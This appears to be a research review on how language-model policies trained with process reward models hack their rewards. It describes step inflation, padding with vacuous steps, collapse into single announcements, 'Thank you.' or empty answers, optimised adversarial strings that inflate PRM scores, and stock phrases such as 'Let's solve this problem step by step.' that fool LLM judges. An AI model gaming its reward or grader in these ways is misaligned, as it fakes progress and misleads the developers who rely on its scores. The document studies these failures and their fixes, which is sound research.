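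The near-zero effect of extra words conflicts with *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which found that individual steps consistently scored higher after they were lengthened, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them. But *CoLD* compares scores for the lengthened steps themselves, whereas *Reward Under Attack* uses only the last or lowest step score in each solution, which may belong to a step that barely changed. *CoLD* also added a correction for length to a Qwen PRM and used it to choose among 16 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The chosen solutions were 44% shorter, and accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. The correction includes a direct penalty on length, so shorter choices were expected, but the gain in accuracy suggests that the PRM's preference for length had caused it to select some wrong answers over correct ones.

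### What optimisation finds

Fixed edits only test weaknesses that researchers have thought of, so Tiwari and colleagues also searched for text that raises the reward. They used gradients, which show how a small change in the input changes the reward. They started with eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and optimised a single string of up to 100 tokens to add to all of them.

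With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the reward for eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92, so its effect wasn't limited to the solutions used in the search. The strings consisted mostly of formatting marks and connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus". The reward from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the reward from the Qwen PRM fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

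Part of the Qwen PRM's resistance comes from the aggregation rule. For Skywork, only the last step's score counted, and the string at the end of the solution could affect it directly. For Qwen, the lowest score counted, so a string placed before the solution had to raise the score of every weak step. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the two PRMs would differ under the same rule, and the sample is small, at eight solutions.

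A search of this kind needs access to the PRM's internals and produces unnatural text. To see what would happen in ordinary training, the team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on AIME 2024 problems, with the score from the smaller Skywork PRM as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning.

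The team then tested how much of this gain came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The PRM gave the untrained policy's solutions an average score of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, but the trained policy's average fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning. Accuracy stayed near zero on the training problems, so much of what survived rephrasing was probably wrong mathematics that the PRM also overrated.

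The 43% figure seems inconsistent with the earlier edits, in which rephrasing lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02. However, the two tests used PRMs of different sizes, and the smaller one had already proved far easier to exploit with optimised strings. The tests also used different text. The earlier edits replaced one ordinary wording with another, whereas this test rephrased solutions from a policy that had been trained towards phrases the PRM scores highly, so rephrasing may have removed those phrases. If this difference in text explains the result, a PRM can pass a style test on fixed text and still reward style in training. But the team did not rephrase the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, so some of the drop may be what any rewording would cause with the smaller PRM on such hard problems.

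The training run also made exploitation unusually likely. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost none of them, so the policy had little chance of earning reward through correct solutions. It would also have learned very little from a verified outcome reward, because nearly every group of samples would have contained only wrong answers. The run shows that a policy can raise this PRM's score without solving problems, but not how often a stronger policy would do so on problems it can solve.

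### Correct, promising and useful

Process reward models score filler highly because their labels measure whether a step is correct, or whether it is promising, meaning likely to lead to the right answer. A step is useful only if it makes the right answer more likely than it was before. The fraction problem from the first section shows how these qualities can differ. Suppose that after writing 5x = 2(3x − 7), a model reaches the right answer, 14, with a probability of 0.875. The other probabilities in the table are illustrative.

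| Next step | Correct | Promising: chance of reaching 14 | Useful: change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| So 5x = 6x − 14. | Yes | 0.95 | +0.075 |
| The equation is 5x = 2(3x − 7). | Yes | 0.875 | 0 |
| So 25x² = 4(3x − 7)². | Yes | 0.50 | −0.375 |
| So 5x = 6x − 7. | No | 0.125 | −0.75 |

The second line is correct and promising but has no use, because it only repeats the equation. The squared equation is also correct, but it introduces a second, false solution and makes the problem harder.

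A label based on sampled endings measures the chance of reaching a correct answer after a step. A step that neither helps nor hurts leaves that chance unchanged, so it gets the same score as the step before it. The restatement gets 0.875 because the model had already set up the equation properly. Even a PRM that estimated every probability perfectly would give the restatement that score each time it was repeated.

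Hard labels push such scores higher still, because a single successful ending is enough. The Qwen team used eight endings in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. If each ending succeeds with probability p, the step gets a label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸

For p = 0.3, the chance of a label of 1 is 94%, so a vacuous opening line on a problem the model usually fails would almost always count as a good step. A wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten also gets a label of 1 in 57% of cases. The team tried requiring more successful endings, but its PRMs then became worse at both choosing solutions and finding errors. A stricter rule probably rejects too many sound steps on hard problems, where the model often fails through later mistakes. *SCAN*, a study of noise in these labels, likewise found that they both overestimate and underestimate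 correctness.

Human annotators and language-model judges usually look for the first error, which avoids crediting a wrong step because the solution happened to reach the right answer. But they check only whether a step is wrong, and none of these labels measures whether it is useful, so restatements and vacuous steps pass.

### Noisy labels and missing examples

Better labels help PRMs detect false claims. The Qwen team trained PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions with two kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, which scores how well a model finds the first error in a solution and recognises solutions without errors. The PRM trained on labels from sampled endings averaged 40.1, and the one trained on labels from a language-model judge averaged 46.5. A PRM trained on only 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K reached 56.5. When the team kept only the solutions where sampling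 and the judge agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data remained.

The released Qwen PRM uses this filter and scored 73.5. In solutions that reach a correct answer through a wrong step, which sampled endings tend to mislabel, it caught the error 54% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM. But it also scored 49.0 on redundancy and gave the largest increases for restatements. Cleaning the labels made it better at finding wrong steps, but neither sampling nor the judge tests whether a step is needed.

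Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias towards high scores mainly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. PRMs are typically trained with cross-entropy, which pulls each score towards the share of correct labels among steps the model can't distinguish. With this mix, a PRM with no information about whether a step is correct would minimize its loss by scoring it 0.73, which is above the usual pass mark of 0.5.

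Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same partial solution, and rewards it for scoring the right step above the wrong one. To make harder pairs, PRISM uses a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step, because it comes too soon. Training moves from easy pairs to harder ones. PRISM cut the share of flawed PRMBench steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of good steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

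A control experiment suggests that imbalance is only part of the cause. When the team fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on the same right and wrong steps with ordinary cross-entropy, the model still accepted 67.3% of flawed steps, compared with 61.8% after fine-tuning with the pairwise loss. Balancing the examples therefore made little difference on its own, at least in a short round of fine-tuning.

The team also used both versions of the PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy trained with PRISM had an accuracy of 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH problems, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% for the policy trained with the original PRM. The PRISM policy scored slightly lower on Minerva and OlympiadBench. These figures compare the two rewards, so they don't show how much either improved on the untrained policy.

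PRISM helped much less with redundancy, raising the PRM's score from 49.1 to at most 53.5. Its wrong steps contain errors or come too early, so few of them are true and well placed but unnecessary. Ordinary training data has few such examples either, because it comes from models trying to answer questions, which rarely restate the same equation ten times. The Qwen team also dropped every step after the first one labelled wrong, and annotators for PRM800K mostly stopped there too. PRMs trained this way have seen little or no labelled text after a mistake, which is where the ten fillers in the earlier example appeared.

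## Do models trained on step scores learn to write more steps?

Policies trained on step scores often learn to write more steps, even when the reward doesn't sum the scores. In the worst reported run, accuracy collapsed, while in milder ones the solutions stayed correct but became about twice as long as necessary. Researchers call this step inflation when the extra steps raise the reward without improving correctness.

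### A sum of scores on top of the checked answer

Gao and colleagues gave an early, detailed demonstration of this in October 2024. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics questions with known answers, and tested it on MATH. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, at most 1. They built the PRM from the same model and trained it on hard labels, which were based on eight endings that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for each step.

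The table shows accuracy when the policy always chooses the most likely next token (greedy) and when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampled). An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Checked answer | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Checked answer + ORM | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Checked answer + PRM, epoch 1 | 11.2% | 14.7% |
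| Checked answer + normalised PRM, epoch 2 | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Checked answer + normalised PRM, epoch 5 | 12.4% | 12.8% |

With the PRM added, greedy accuracy fell to less than half its starting level within one epoch. Gao and colleagues report this early result because accuracy deteriorated badly in later epochs. Sampled accuracy fell much less, from 16.8% to 14.7%. Greedy decoding was more accurate than sampling before training but less accurate afterward, which suggests that useless text had become the policy's most likely output and that sampling sometimes avoided it.

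The number of steps and the text length both rose sharply in the PRM run. In the ORM run, they stayed close to their levels in the run that rewarded only the checked answer. Since the ORM scores each solution only once, this comparison suggests that rewarding every step caused the growth.

When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy began one sample with "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers." and "Establish formula.", which name the stages of a solution without carrying them out. The PRM scored these lines between 0.96 and 0.98. By the end, the steps had shrunk to single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The sample's return was 146.42. Since a correct answer adds 5 and each step adds at most 1, the text must have had at least 142 steps.

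With these weights, the reward for a correct answer gave the policy little incentive to do the mathematics. Six lines like "Understand pattern." add more reward than a correct answer does, and so do 42 lines that score 0.12 each.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model was also too weak. Its weight was 0.1, so adding a line that scores 0.98 increases the net reward until the policy is about 18,000 times more likely to write that line than the starting model is (0.1 × ln 18,000 ≈ 0.98). For a line that scores 0.12, the limit is only about 3.3 times. But repeated lines probably incur little penalty, because a language model that has just seen the same line several times already assigns a high probability to another copy.

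The PRM was easy to exploit because it was small and because hard labels tend to mark vacuous opening lines as good. The experiment shows that checking the answer doesn't prevent step inflation, but a stronger PRM might not fail so quickly.

### Why simple corrections did not cure it

Gao and colleagues tested the length penalty and length normalisation (dividing by the number of steps) only on the padded baseball-card solution. They did not train a policy with either method. Every padded version kept the correct answer, so any difference in return came from the step scores.

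When step scores were simply summed, adding nonsense lines or repeating middle steps raised the return far above the original solution's. The length penalty didn't prevent this, since padding can score as well as genuine steps. The formula in the paper multiplies the penalty by the step's position, so it penalises later steps more. This would eventually stop the padding, but would also penalise unpadded solutions to problems that need many steps.

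Length normalisation worked better, but repeating the final sentence enough times still raised the return. That sentence, which only states the answer, presumably scored above the solution's average.

As a baseline in *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on a reward that mixed the mean step score from the Qwen PRM with the checked answer. All three were less accurate than when trained with the checked answer alone, by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points on average over eight benchmarks. They still improved on their starting accuracy, so averaging the step scores seems to have prevented the collapse that summing them caused.

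*DeepSeekMath* uses the third correction, score normalisation, and Gao and colleagues did train a policy with it. After two epochs, accuracy was almost as high as with a reward based only on checking the answer, but it fell sharply from the third epoch, to 12.4% by the fifth. Normalised scores can still reward padding that scores above average and can also reward leaving steps out, so either could explain the decline.

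By contrast, accuracy stayed between 30.3% and 31.4% with the paper's fixes, Clip and Delta, which limit the reward a solution can get from its steps.

### Step inflation with a stronger scorer

Rahman and colleagues found step inflation with a much larger PRM. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to explain its judgement of each step, mark the step correct or incorrect, and then give a verdict on the whole solution. A 32-billion-parameter model produced the training labels by checking each solution 16 times without seeing the known answer, and the majority decided each step's label. These labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 hand-marked steps.

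The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per solution. When the PRM's overall verdict was the only reward, the policy averaged 41.1% on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, compared with 38% when it was trained with a verified outcome reward. The PRM was therefore good enough to train a policy when its step judgements didn't enter the reward directly.

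When Rahman and colleagues based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps marked correct and 60% on the verdict, the average number of steps and the training reward rose together. The resulting policy was the least accurate of the four they compared, each trained with a different reward formula.

One example compares the policy's solutions to the same problem at two points in training. The problem is to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 updates, the policy solved it in 19 steps. After 270 updates, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, 70. In the later solution, the policy states that it needs to understand the notation, uses separate steps to say that each number is written in base b, and takes nine steps for a conversion that had taken two.

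It also contains a mistake that the shorter solution avoids. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then uses two more steps to rule 14 out. This example shows how padding can pay even when the answer is right. Suppose the PRM marks only that line wrong and accepts the solution. The reward is then

0.4 × 38/39 + 0.6 = 0.990

A 19-step solution with one wrong step would get 0.979. If half the solutions in a group got 0.990 and half got 0.979, the gap would be only 0.011, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages would be +1 and −1. These are the same as when the verdict is the only reward and half the solutions pass. On problems the policy reliably solves, tiny differences in the fraction can therefore produce full-sized updates.

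Rahman and colleagues attribute this policy's lower accuracy to step inflation, but the formula also gives partial credit to wrong solutions. A wrong solution with nine correct steps out of ten earns 0.36 without any padding. This partial credit may also have reduced accuracy, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

They saw even stronger growth with a rule they call selective advantage, which takes the advantage from the PRM's overall verdict on a solution. If the advantage is positive, the rule reinforces only the steps marked correct, and if it is negative, the rule discourages only the steps marked incorrect. This is meant to avoid punishing good steps in failed solutions or rewarding bad steps in successful ones.

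The number of steps grew throughout training under this rule, with no sign of levelling off. As solutions got longer, the PRM had trouble judging them and marked few steps wrong, which weakens the penalty for failure. If the PRM finds five errors in a failed ten-step solution, the rule discourages half the steps. If it finds only two in a failed 60-step solution, the rule discourages one step in 30 and leaves the rest alone. When a long solution succeeds, the rule reinforces nearly all the steps. So the policy gains from writing solutions that are too long for the PRM to check properly.

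Selective advantage also gave the highest accuracy in the comparison, 44.0%. That result presumably included a penalty on the number of steps, since Rahman and colleagues report the runaway growth for the version without one. The rule that led to one-step solutions in their experiments came from *RL Tango*, a 2025 method for training a policy and a verifier together. *RL Tango* used the rule to remove the bias towards step length.

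### Splitting steps to move the first mistake

A PRM can encourage extra steps even if the reward doesn't include its numerical scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues use the Qwen PRM only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution, which they define as the first step that scores below 0.8. Before subtracting the group average, they give a correct solution a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, they give 0.5 to all the text before the first mistake and 0 to the rest.

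The policy labels its own steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. If a long step contains an error near its end, the whole step earns no reward. If the policy splits that step into several short ones, the correct steps before the first mistake earn a reward. The number of steps rose substantially during training.

In one example, the policy used 26 steps for a short problem about two linear functions, and step 13 repeated step 6 word for word. A policy trained with a modified reward solved the same problem in four steps. The modification removes the reward for the last part of the text before a mistake, so the policy gains much less from splitting its text into more steps.

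Inflation did much less damage here than in the PPO experiment. For the 4-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy over the eight benchmarks was 33.7% with a reward for the checked answer alone, 34.4% with the reward that caused the inflation, and 35.4% with the modified reward. The differences are small, but the extra steps evidently didn't cause a collapse. Some of the splitting makes the feedback more accurate, because it separates correct reasoning from the error that follows it. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the numbered format and remains vulnerable to inflation, and call for a more principled solution.

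The same incentive exists outside mathematics. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. When the answer was correct, each sentence of reasoning earned +1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not. A model can collect that reward by restating the passage, and the researchers added a penalty for sentences that contribute little information.

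### When extra steps are useful

A rising step count doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting its reward, because extra steps can also correct wrong answers. For example, a model may check its answer by substituting it back into the equation, or notice a mistake and try another method. Comparing the accuracy of longer and shorter solutions to the same problem helps distinguish useful steps from padding.

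Models write more when they struggle, so comparing long solutions with short ones doesn't show whether the extra text causes errors. For *Re²*, a training method that lets a model abandon a poor start, researchers cut off wrong solutions at different points and had models continue from there. The more of a wrong solution a model was given, the less likely it was to recover. For most wrong solutions, the first 20% was enough to reduce accuracy significantly. A long solution may therefore be wrong because it started badly, not because of its length.

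Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, controlled for this by comparing solutions that followed the same plan. They sampled many solutions to each question from 25 models and paired shorter ones with others at least 1.5 times as long. For one Qwen model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across all solutions, but almost none among solutions that followed the same plan. On MATH-500, the longer solutions from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

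For some models, the longer solutions were more accurate, by 1.9 points for a family distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and by 7.9 points for an older Mistral model on grade-school problems. To find out why, Wang and Reid had a language model label the extra text without telling it which solutions were right. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when only the longer solution was right than when only the shorter one was. Checking was more common when only the longer solution was right, both for the distilled models and for the independently trained ones.

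The results describe ordinary variation in length, because these models were not being trained on step scores during the study. A model trained on step scores could repeat itself far more than these did. Still, the findings suggest that a step reward would need to distinguish steps that check earlier work from steps that restate it.

Developers can check whether extra length helps during training by comparing solutions to the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts each group of solutions by length, compares the accuracy of the longer and shorter halves, and encourages longer reasoning only on questions where the longer half is more accurate. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual steps. A step gets credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the known answer above its previous high, so a restatement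 that adds nothing gets no credit.

By this standard, the growth in the PPO run was clearly useless, because the policy wrote far more and solved fewer problems. In *Save the Good Prefix*, the policy that wrote fewer steps was slightly more accurate, so the extra steps probably didn't cause the improvement over training on the checked answer alone. Rahman and colleagues' evidence is less direct, because lower overall accuracy and one solution that doubled in length don't show how accuracy varied with length on the same questions.

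An agent can also overdo useful behaviour if it keeps being rewarded for it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit video with one reward for the finished result and another for good intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. When the weight on the intermediate reward was fixed, the agent eventually kept gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before committing to a final result. In all but one type of task, it scored lower than an agent trained only on results.

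## Why do other training runs end in one step or an empty answer?

Step scores can also make a policy write fewer and fewer steps, until it produces a single step, a single sentence or nothing. Researchers have documented this with four rewards. With two of them, the policy still wrote full solutions but stopped dividing them into steps, while with the other two it stopped solving the problem.

### One very long step

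Cheng and colleagues call their method of rewarding the lowest step score PURE. It treats each blank line as the end of a step. The version that subtracted a baseline from every step ended in solutions of one very long step. In that version, the advantage at the first step of a solution with n steps and a total reward of S is

S − n × (average reward per step in the other solutions)

The table shows this for a group of two solutions with the same total reward, one with 3 steps and the other with 9.

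| | 3 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Baseline per step, from the other solution | 0.9 / 9 = 0.1 | 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 |
| Advantage, step-level baseline | 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6 | 0.9 − 9 × 0.3 = −1.8 |
| Advantage, token-level baseline | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The incentive to write fewer steps grows during training. As the policy writes fewer steps for the same total reward, the average reward per step rises, and each extra step lowers a solution's advantage by more. Once the other solutions all have one step worth 0.9, even the 3-step solution has an advantage of −1.8. *Logs of PURE*, the project's training record, shows that the run settled at one step per answer, with a very large number of tokens in that step.

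In one example, the policy had to find the length of the median from Q in a triangle with sides PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32. It placed the triangle on axes incorrectly, making QR equal to 32, and got √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. Because it wrote the whole solution without a blank line, the solution counted as one step and received a single score. If the policy had divided the solution into steps, the PRM could have given the step with the misplaced point its own low score.

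Cheng and colleagues instead adopted a token-level baseline, which doesn't depend on the number of steps. If both solutions in the table are 900 tokens long and their lowest-scoring step comes last, this baseline subtracts about 0.1 from each with a maximum length of 8,192 tokens, so they get the same advantage.

### A whole solution inside one tag

Rahman and colleagues saw a similar collapse with the rule from *RL Tango* that divides each step's verdict by the number of tagged steps. They call this rule global step-reward because the training code normalises these rewards across all the steps in the group. The resulting step advantage gets 20% of the weight, and the PRM's verdict on the whole solution gets 80%.

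Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, and the PRM accepts every step. One has four steps worth 0.25 each, and the other has a single step worth 1. The five step rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step gets (1 − 0.4) / 0.3 = +2, while the first step of the longer solution gets 4 × (0.25 − 0.4) / 0.3 = −2. With the 20% weight, these become +0.4 and −0.4. This difference comes entirely from the number of steps, so on problems that the policy solves reliably, training mainly rewards using fewer tags.

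The policy learned to put its entire solution between one pair of tags. This did less damage than an empty answer would, because most of the reward still depended on the verdict. The rule gave an average accuracy of 41.2% on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, compared with 41.1% from the verdict alone, so the step rewards added almost nothing. The 41.2% probably comes from a version with a penalty that prevented the collapse into one step, since Rahman and colleagues report the collapse for the version without one.

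Their run doesn't show that *RL Tango*'s own training collapses this way. *RL Tango* checks the final answer instead of relying on a PRM's verdict, and it keeps training its verifier, with a penalty when the verifier's step numbers don't match the solution's. But the arithmetic above still applies to *RL Tango* whenever both answers are right.

### "Thank you." or nothing

When PURE trained with the token-level baseline and only PRM scores as the reward, its policies improved at first, but every run eventually ended in reward hacking. The policies most often gave answers such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or produced no text at all.

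Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM processing text from left to right, so the score for a step depends only on the question and the text up to that point. An opening line gets the same score whether a full solution follows or the answer ends there. In the PRM's training data, a solution normally followed a harmless opening line, and annotators had no reason to mark the line wrong.

When the reward is the lowest step score in a response, the model has more incentive to stop early. If the step "Thank you." scores 0.9, further steps can't raise the reward above 0.9, and any step that scores lower reduces it.

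Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's code with three random seeds per setting. They compared two PRMs built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human step labels, while the other learned instead from a language model's probabilities that steps were correct.

With the human-labelled PRM, a 7-billion-parameter policy began writing empty or extremely short answers, such as a few line breaks, after about 30 updates. The PRM scored these at about 0.65, close to the 0.73 share of correct steps in PRM800K. It may have defaulted to that average, since an empty answer contains nothing to judge.

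The collapse came much sooner than in Cheng and colleagues' main run, which lasted until update 270. This may be partly because Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the learning rate in the runs with PRM scores alone.

With the other PRM, the same policy lasted until about update 100, then learned to write one correct step and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and wrote nothing more. The PRM scored this step at 0.99. Unlike "Thank you.", the step contains an easy mathematical claim that can be checked.

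Two policies based on mathematics models completed all 532 updates with this second PRM as their only reward and showed no sign of collapse. This is evidence against Cheng and colleagues' view that reward hacking is inevitable when a PRM is the only reward, although the policies might still have started reward hacking with longer training.

### One sentence for every problem

In the most extreme case, Tiwari and colleagues repeated their AIME 2024 training run with the Qwen PRM, using its lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates, and accuracy fell to 0%. For every problem, the policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

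Once every sampled solution is the same sentence, they all get the same reward, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and the PRM's scores can no longer change the policy. Only a penalty for drifting from the starting model could then move the policy away from that sentence.

The policy could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so real attempts were likely to contain a low-scoring step, which gave the announcement an unusually large advantage. Stronger policies are also at risk. The 7-billion-parameter policies in the PURE experiments collapsed even though they could solve most MATH-500 problems.

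### Why making no claims scores best

A PRM trained to find errors gives a high score to any step in which it finds none. If the reward depends on the lowest step score, adding claims can lower a solution's reward but never raise it, so the safest text makes no claims. Tiwari and colleagues call this "vacuous safety".

Even a policy that never makes a mistake can lose reward this way, because PRMs sometimes reject correct steps. On PRMBench, Agrawal and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM rejected 4.3% of good steps. Suppose a solution earns 1 if every step passes and 0 otherwise, and the PRM's mistakes are independent. Ten correct steps then earn an average of

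0.957¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

An announcement that always passes earns 1. The gap widens on problems that need more steps, and real mistakes widen it further.

A PRM that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer should be harder to exploit in this way, since an announcement doesn't make a hard problem easier. The smaller Skywork PRM is this type, which may be why the policy trained against it kept writing long, flawed solutions instead of one sentence. But the Skywork reward also used the last step's score instead of the lowest, which could also explain the difference.

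The one-step solutions in PURE and ScalePRM come mainly from a baseline that penalizes each extra step. The incentive to avoid claims doesn't explain them, because they still contain the policy's full reasoning. The two causes can overlap, though, because when a solution is scored by its lowest step score, merging ten steps into one leaves only one score that could be low, rather than ten.

### What the remedies fix

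Changing the baseline can remove the penalty for extra steps. PURE's token-level baseline does this, and subtracting one average from each solution's total would do the same for global step-reward, where both solutions in the example total 1. But the "Thank you." answers appeared even with PURE's corrected baseline. Gadetsky and colleagues also found that this baseline doesn't always prevent one-step solutions. When they trained a third PRM on step labels from their unsupervised PRM, the policy again learned to write a complete solution as one long step. The solution in their example was correct and even checked its answer. Since the baseline no longer favoured fewer steps, a likely cause is that the reward is based on the lowest step score.

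A required answer format would reject empty answers and bare announcements. Rahman and colleagues rewarded only solutions with exactly one answer tag, one boxed answer and nothing after the answer. They needed these rules because the policy had learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question about walking times, when the correct answer was 204, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The PRM gave the whole text a reward of 1.0. Without the rules, accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero.

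Format rules don't check whether the answer follows from the reasoning. A policy could still write an announcement and put a guess in the box, leaving the PRM to penalise the guess. The rules also allow a whole solution inside one tag. A minimum number of steps would prevent that, but the policy could reach the minimum by padding.

Rewarding correct final answers gives the policy an incentive to attempt the problem, if that reward carries enough weight. Cheng and colleagues added a verified outcome reward on about 800 of their 8,000 problems and found that it prevented the collapse in their main run. Gadetsky and colleagues also added one on 10% of the problems, but their policies still collapsed with the human-labelled PRM. The smallest policy collapsed earlier with the outcome reward than without it.

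A rough calculation suggests that rewarding correct answers on 10% of problems may be too little. An empty answer earned about 0.65 from the PRM. If a policy solves 70% of the problems and a correct answer adds 1 on a tenth of all problems, solving adds only 0.07 per problem on average. Real solutions then earn more than empty ones only if their lowest step scores average above 0.58. Cheng and colleagues used a different PRM, which may have scored empty and real solutions closer together. The check also doesn't prevent one-step solutions, since a solution merged into one step can still have the right answer.

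A judge that sees the whole solution could detect that nothing follows the opening line, and Cheng and colleagues suggest PRMs that write out their judgements as a possible fix. But seeing the whole response isn't enough alone. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare each complete response with the known answer. Training still collapsed into responses of under 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge repeatedly marked correct.

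They then tested "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a complete response to questions from many subjects. The Qwen judge accepted it 70.5% of the time, GPT-4o 23.8%, Claude 4 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 2.2%. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

It did help to train new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as wrong. On the same questions, these judges never accepted the announcement. They also agreed with human markers about as well as before, so they hadn't simply become stricter. The test covered only ten fixed phrases, and a policy in training could find others.

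This training would not work in the same form for a PRM that reads from left to right. Such a PRM scores the first step without access to the later text, and good solutions also begin with the same sentences. If it learned to mark those sentences wrong, it would penalise complete solutions too. To penalise only the unfinished ones, it would need a separate score at the point where the text ends.

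## How do the process score and the accuracy come apart during a run?

In the documented runs, the process score and the accuracy diverged after between 25 and several hundred updates. The score usually kept rising while accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

### Planning without solving

The fastest of these failures came from adding up the step scores. In the PURE experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using 64 problems per update and eight solutions to each. Two of their runs used summed step scores, one with PRM scores alone and one that added a verified outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. Both collapsed at update 25, when the policy had seen a fifth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. In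 *Logs of PURE*, the total process score had risen by update 300, while the share of correct answers had fallen almost to zero.

The PRM was not unusually weak. It averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the previous best score of 56.5.

One training example, a problem about rotating a complex number around a point, shows how the sum misled the policy. The solution had three steps of planning followed by six of working, several of them wrong. This PRM can give negative scores.

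| Step | Part of the solution | PRM score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Working | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Working | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | Working | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Working | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Working | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Working | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Ignoring the baseline, an update on this example makes all three planning steps more likely and all six working steps less likely. Even step 4, which scored 0.90, has a negative return because of the mistakes after it. The policy can avoid those mistakes by writing no working steps. Under PURE's minimum-based reward, all nine returns are negative.

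The policy learned to plan without solving. In one case, it had to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. It wrote seven steps with headings, recommending trigonometric identities and ending with advice to add up the results, but never calculated a value.

Summed scores did not always lead to collapse. According to *Logs of PURE*, training was stable when the verified outcome reward covered all 8,000 problems instead of 800, and the model averaged 51.2%. Rewarding correct answers on every problem was evidently enough to keep the policy finishing its solutions.

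### A late failure and a sudden one

With the minimum-based reward and PRM scores alone, the policy trained normally until update 270, after more than two passes through the problems. The share of correct answers then fell sharply while the process score rose. The best checkpoint saved before the drop averaged 49.3% over the five benchmarks, slightly above the 48.3% from training on the verified outcome reward alone. A developer could therefore recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint, but would need accuracy measurements to choose one.

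Cheng and colleagues also examined a collapse that took only a few updates. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on PRM scores, with a verified outcome reward on a tenth of the problems, and doubled the weight of the PRM scores. Training continued normally until update 360, and wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than correct ones. At update 361, the answer checker began to accept some solutions that were highly repetitive or reached the 8,192-token limit. Rewards and accuracy dropped sharply at update 365. Length and repetition kept rising until about update 380.

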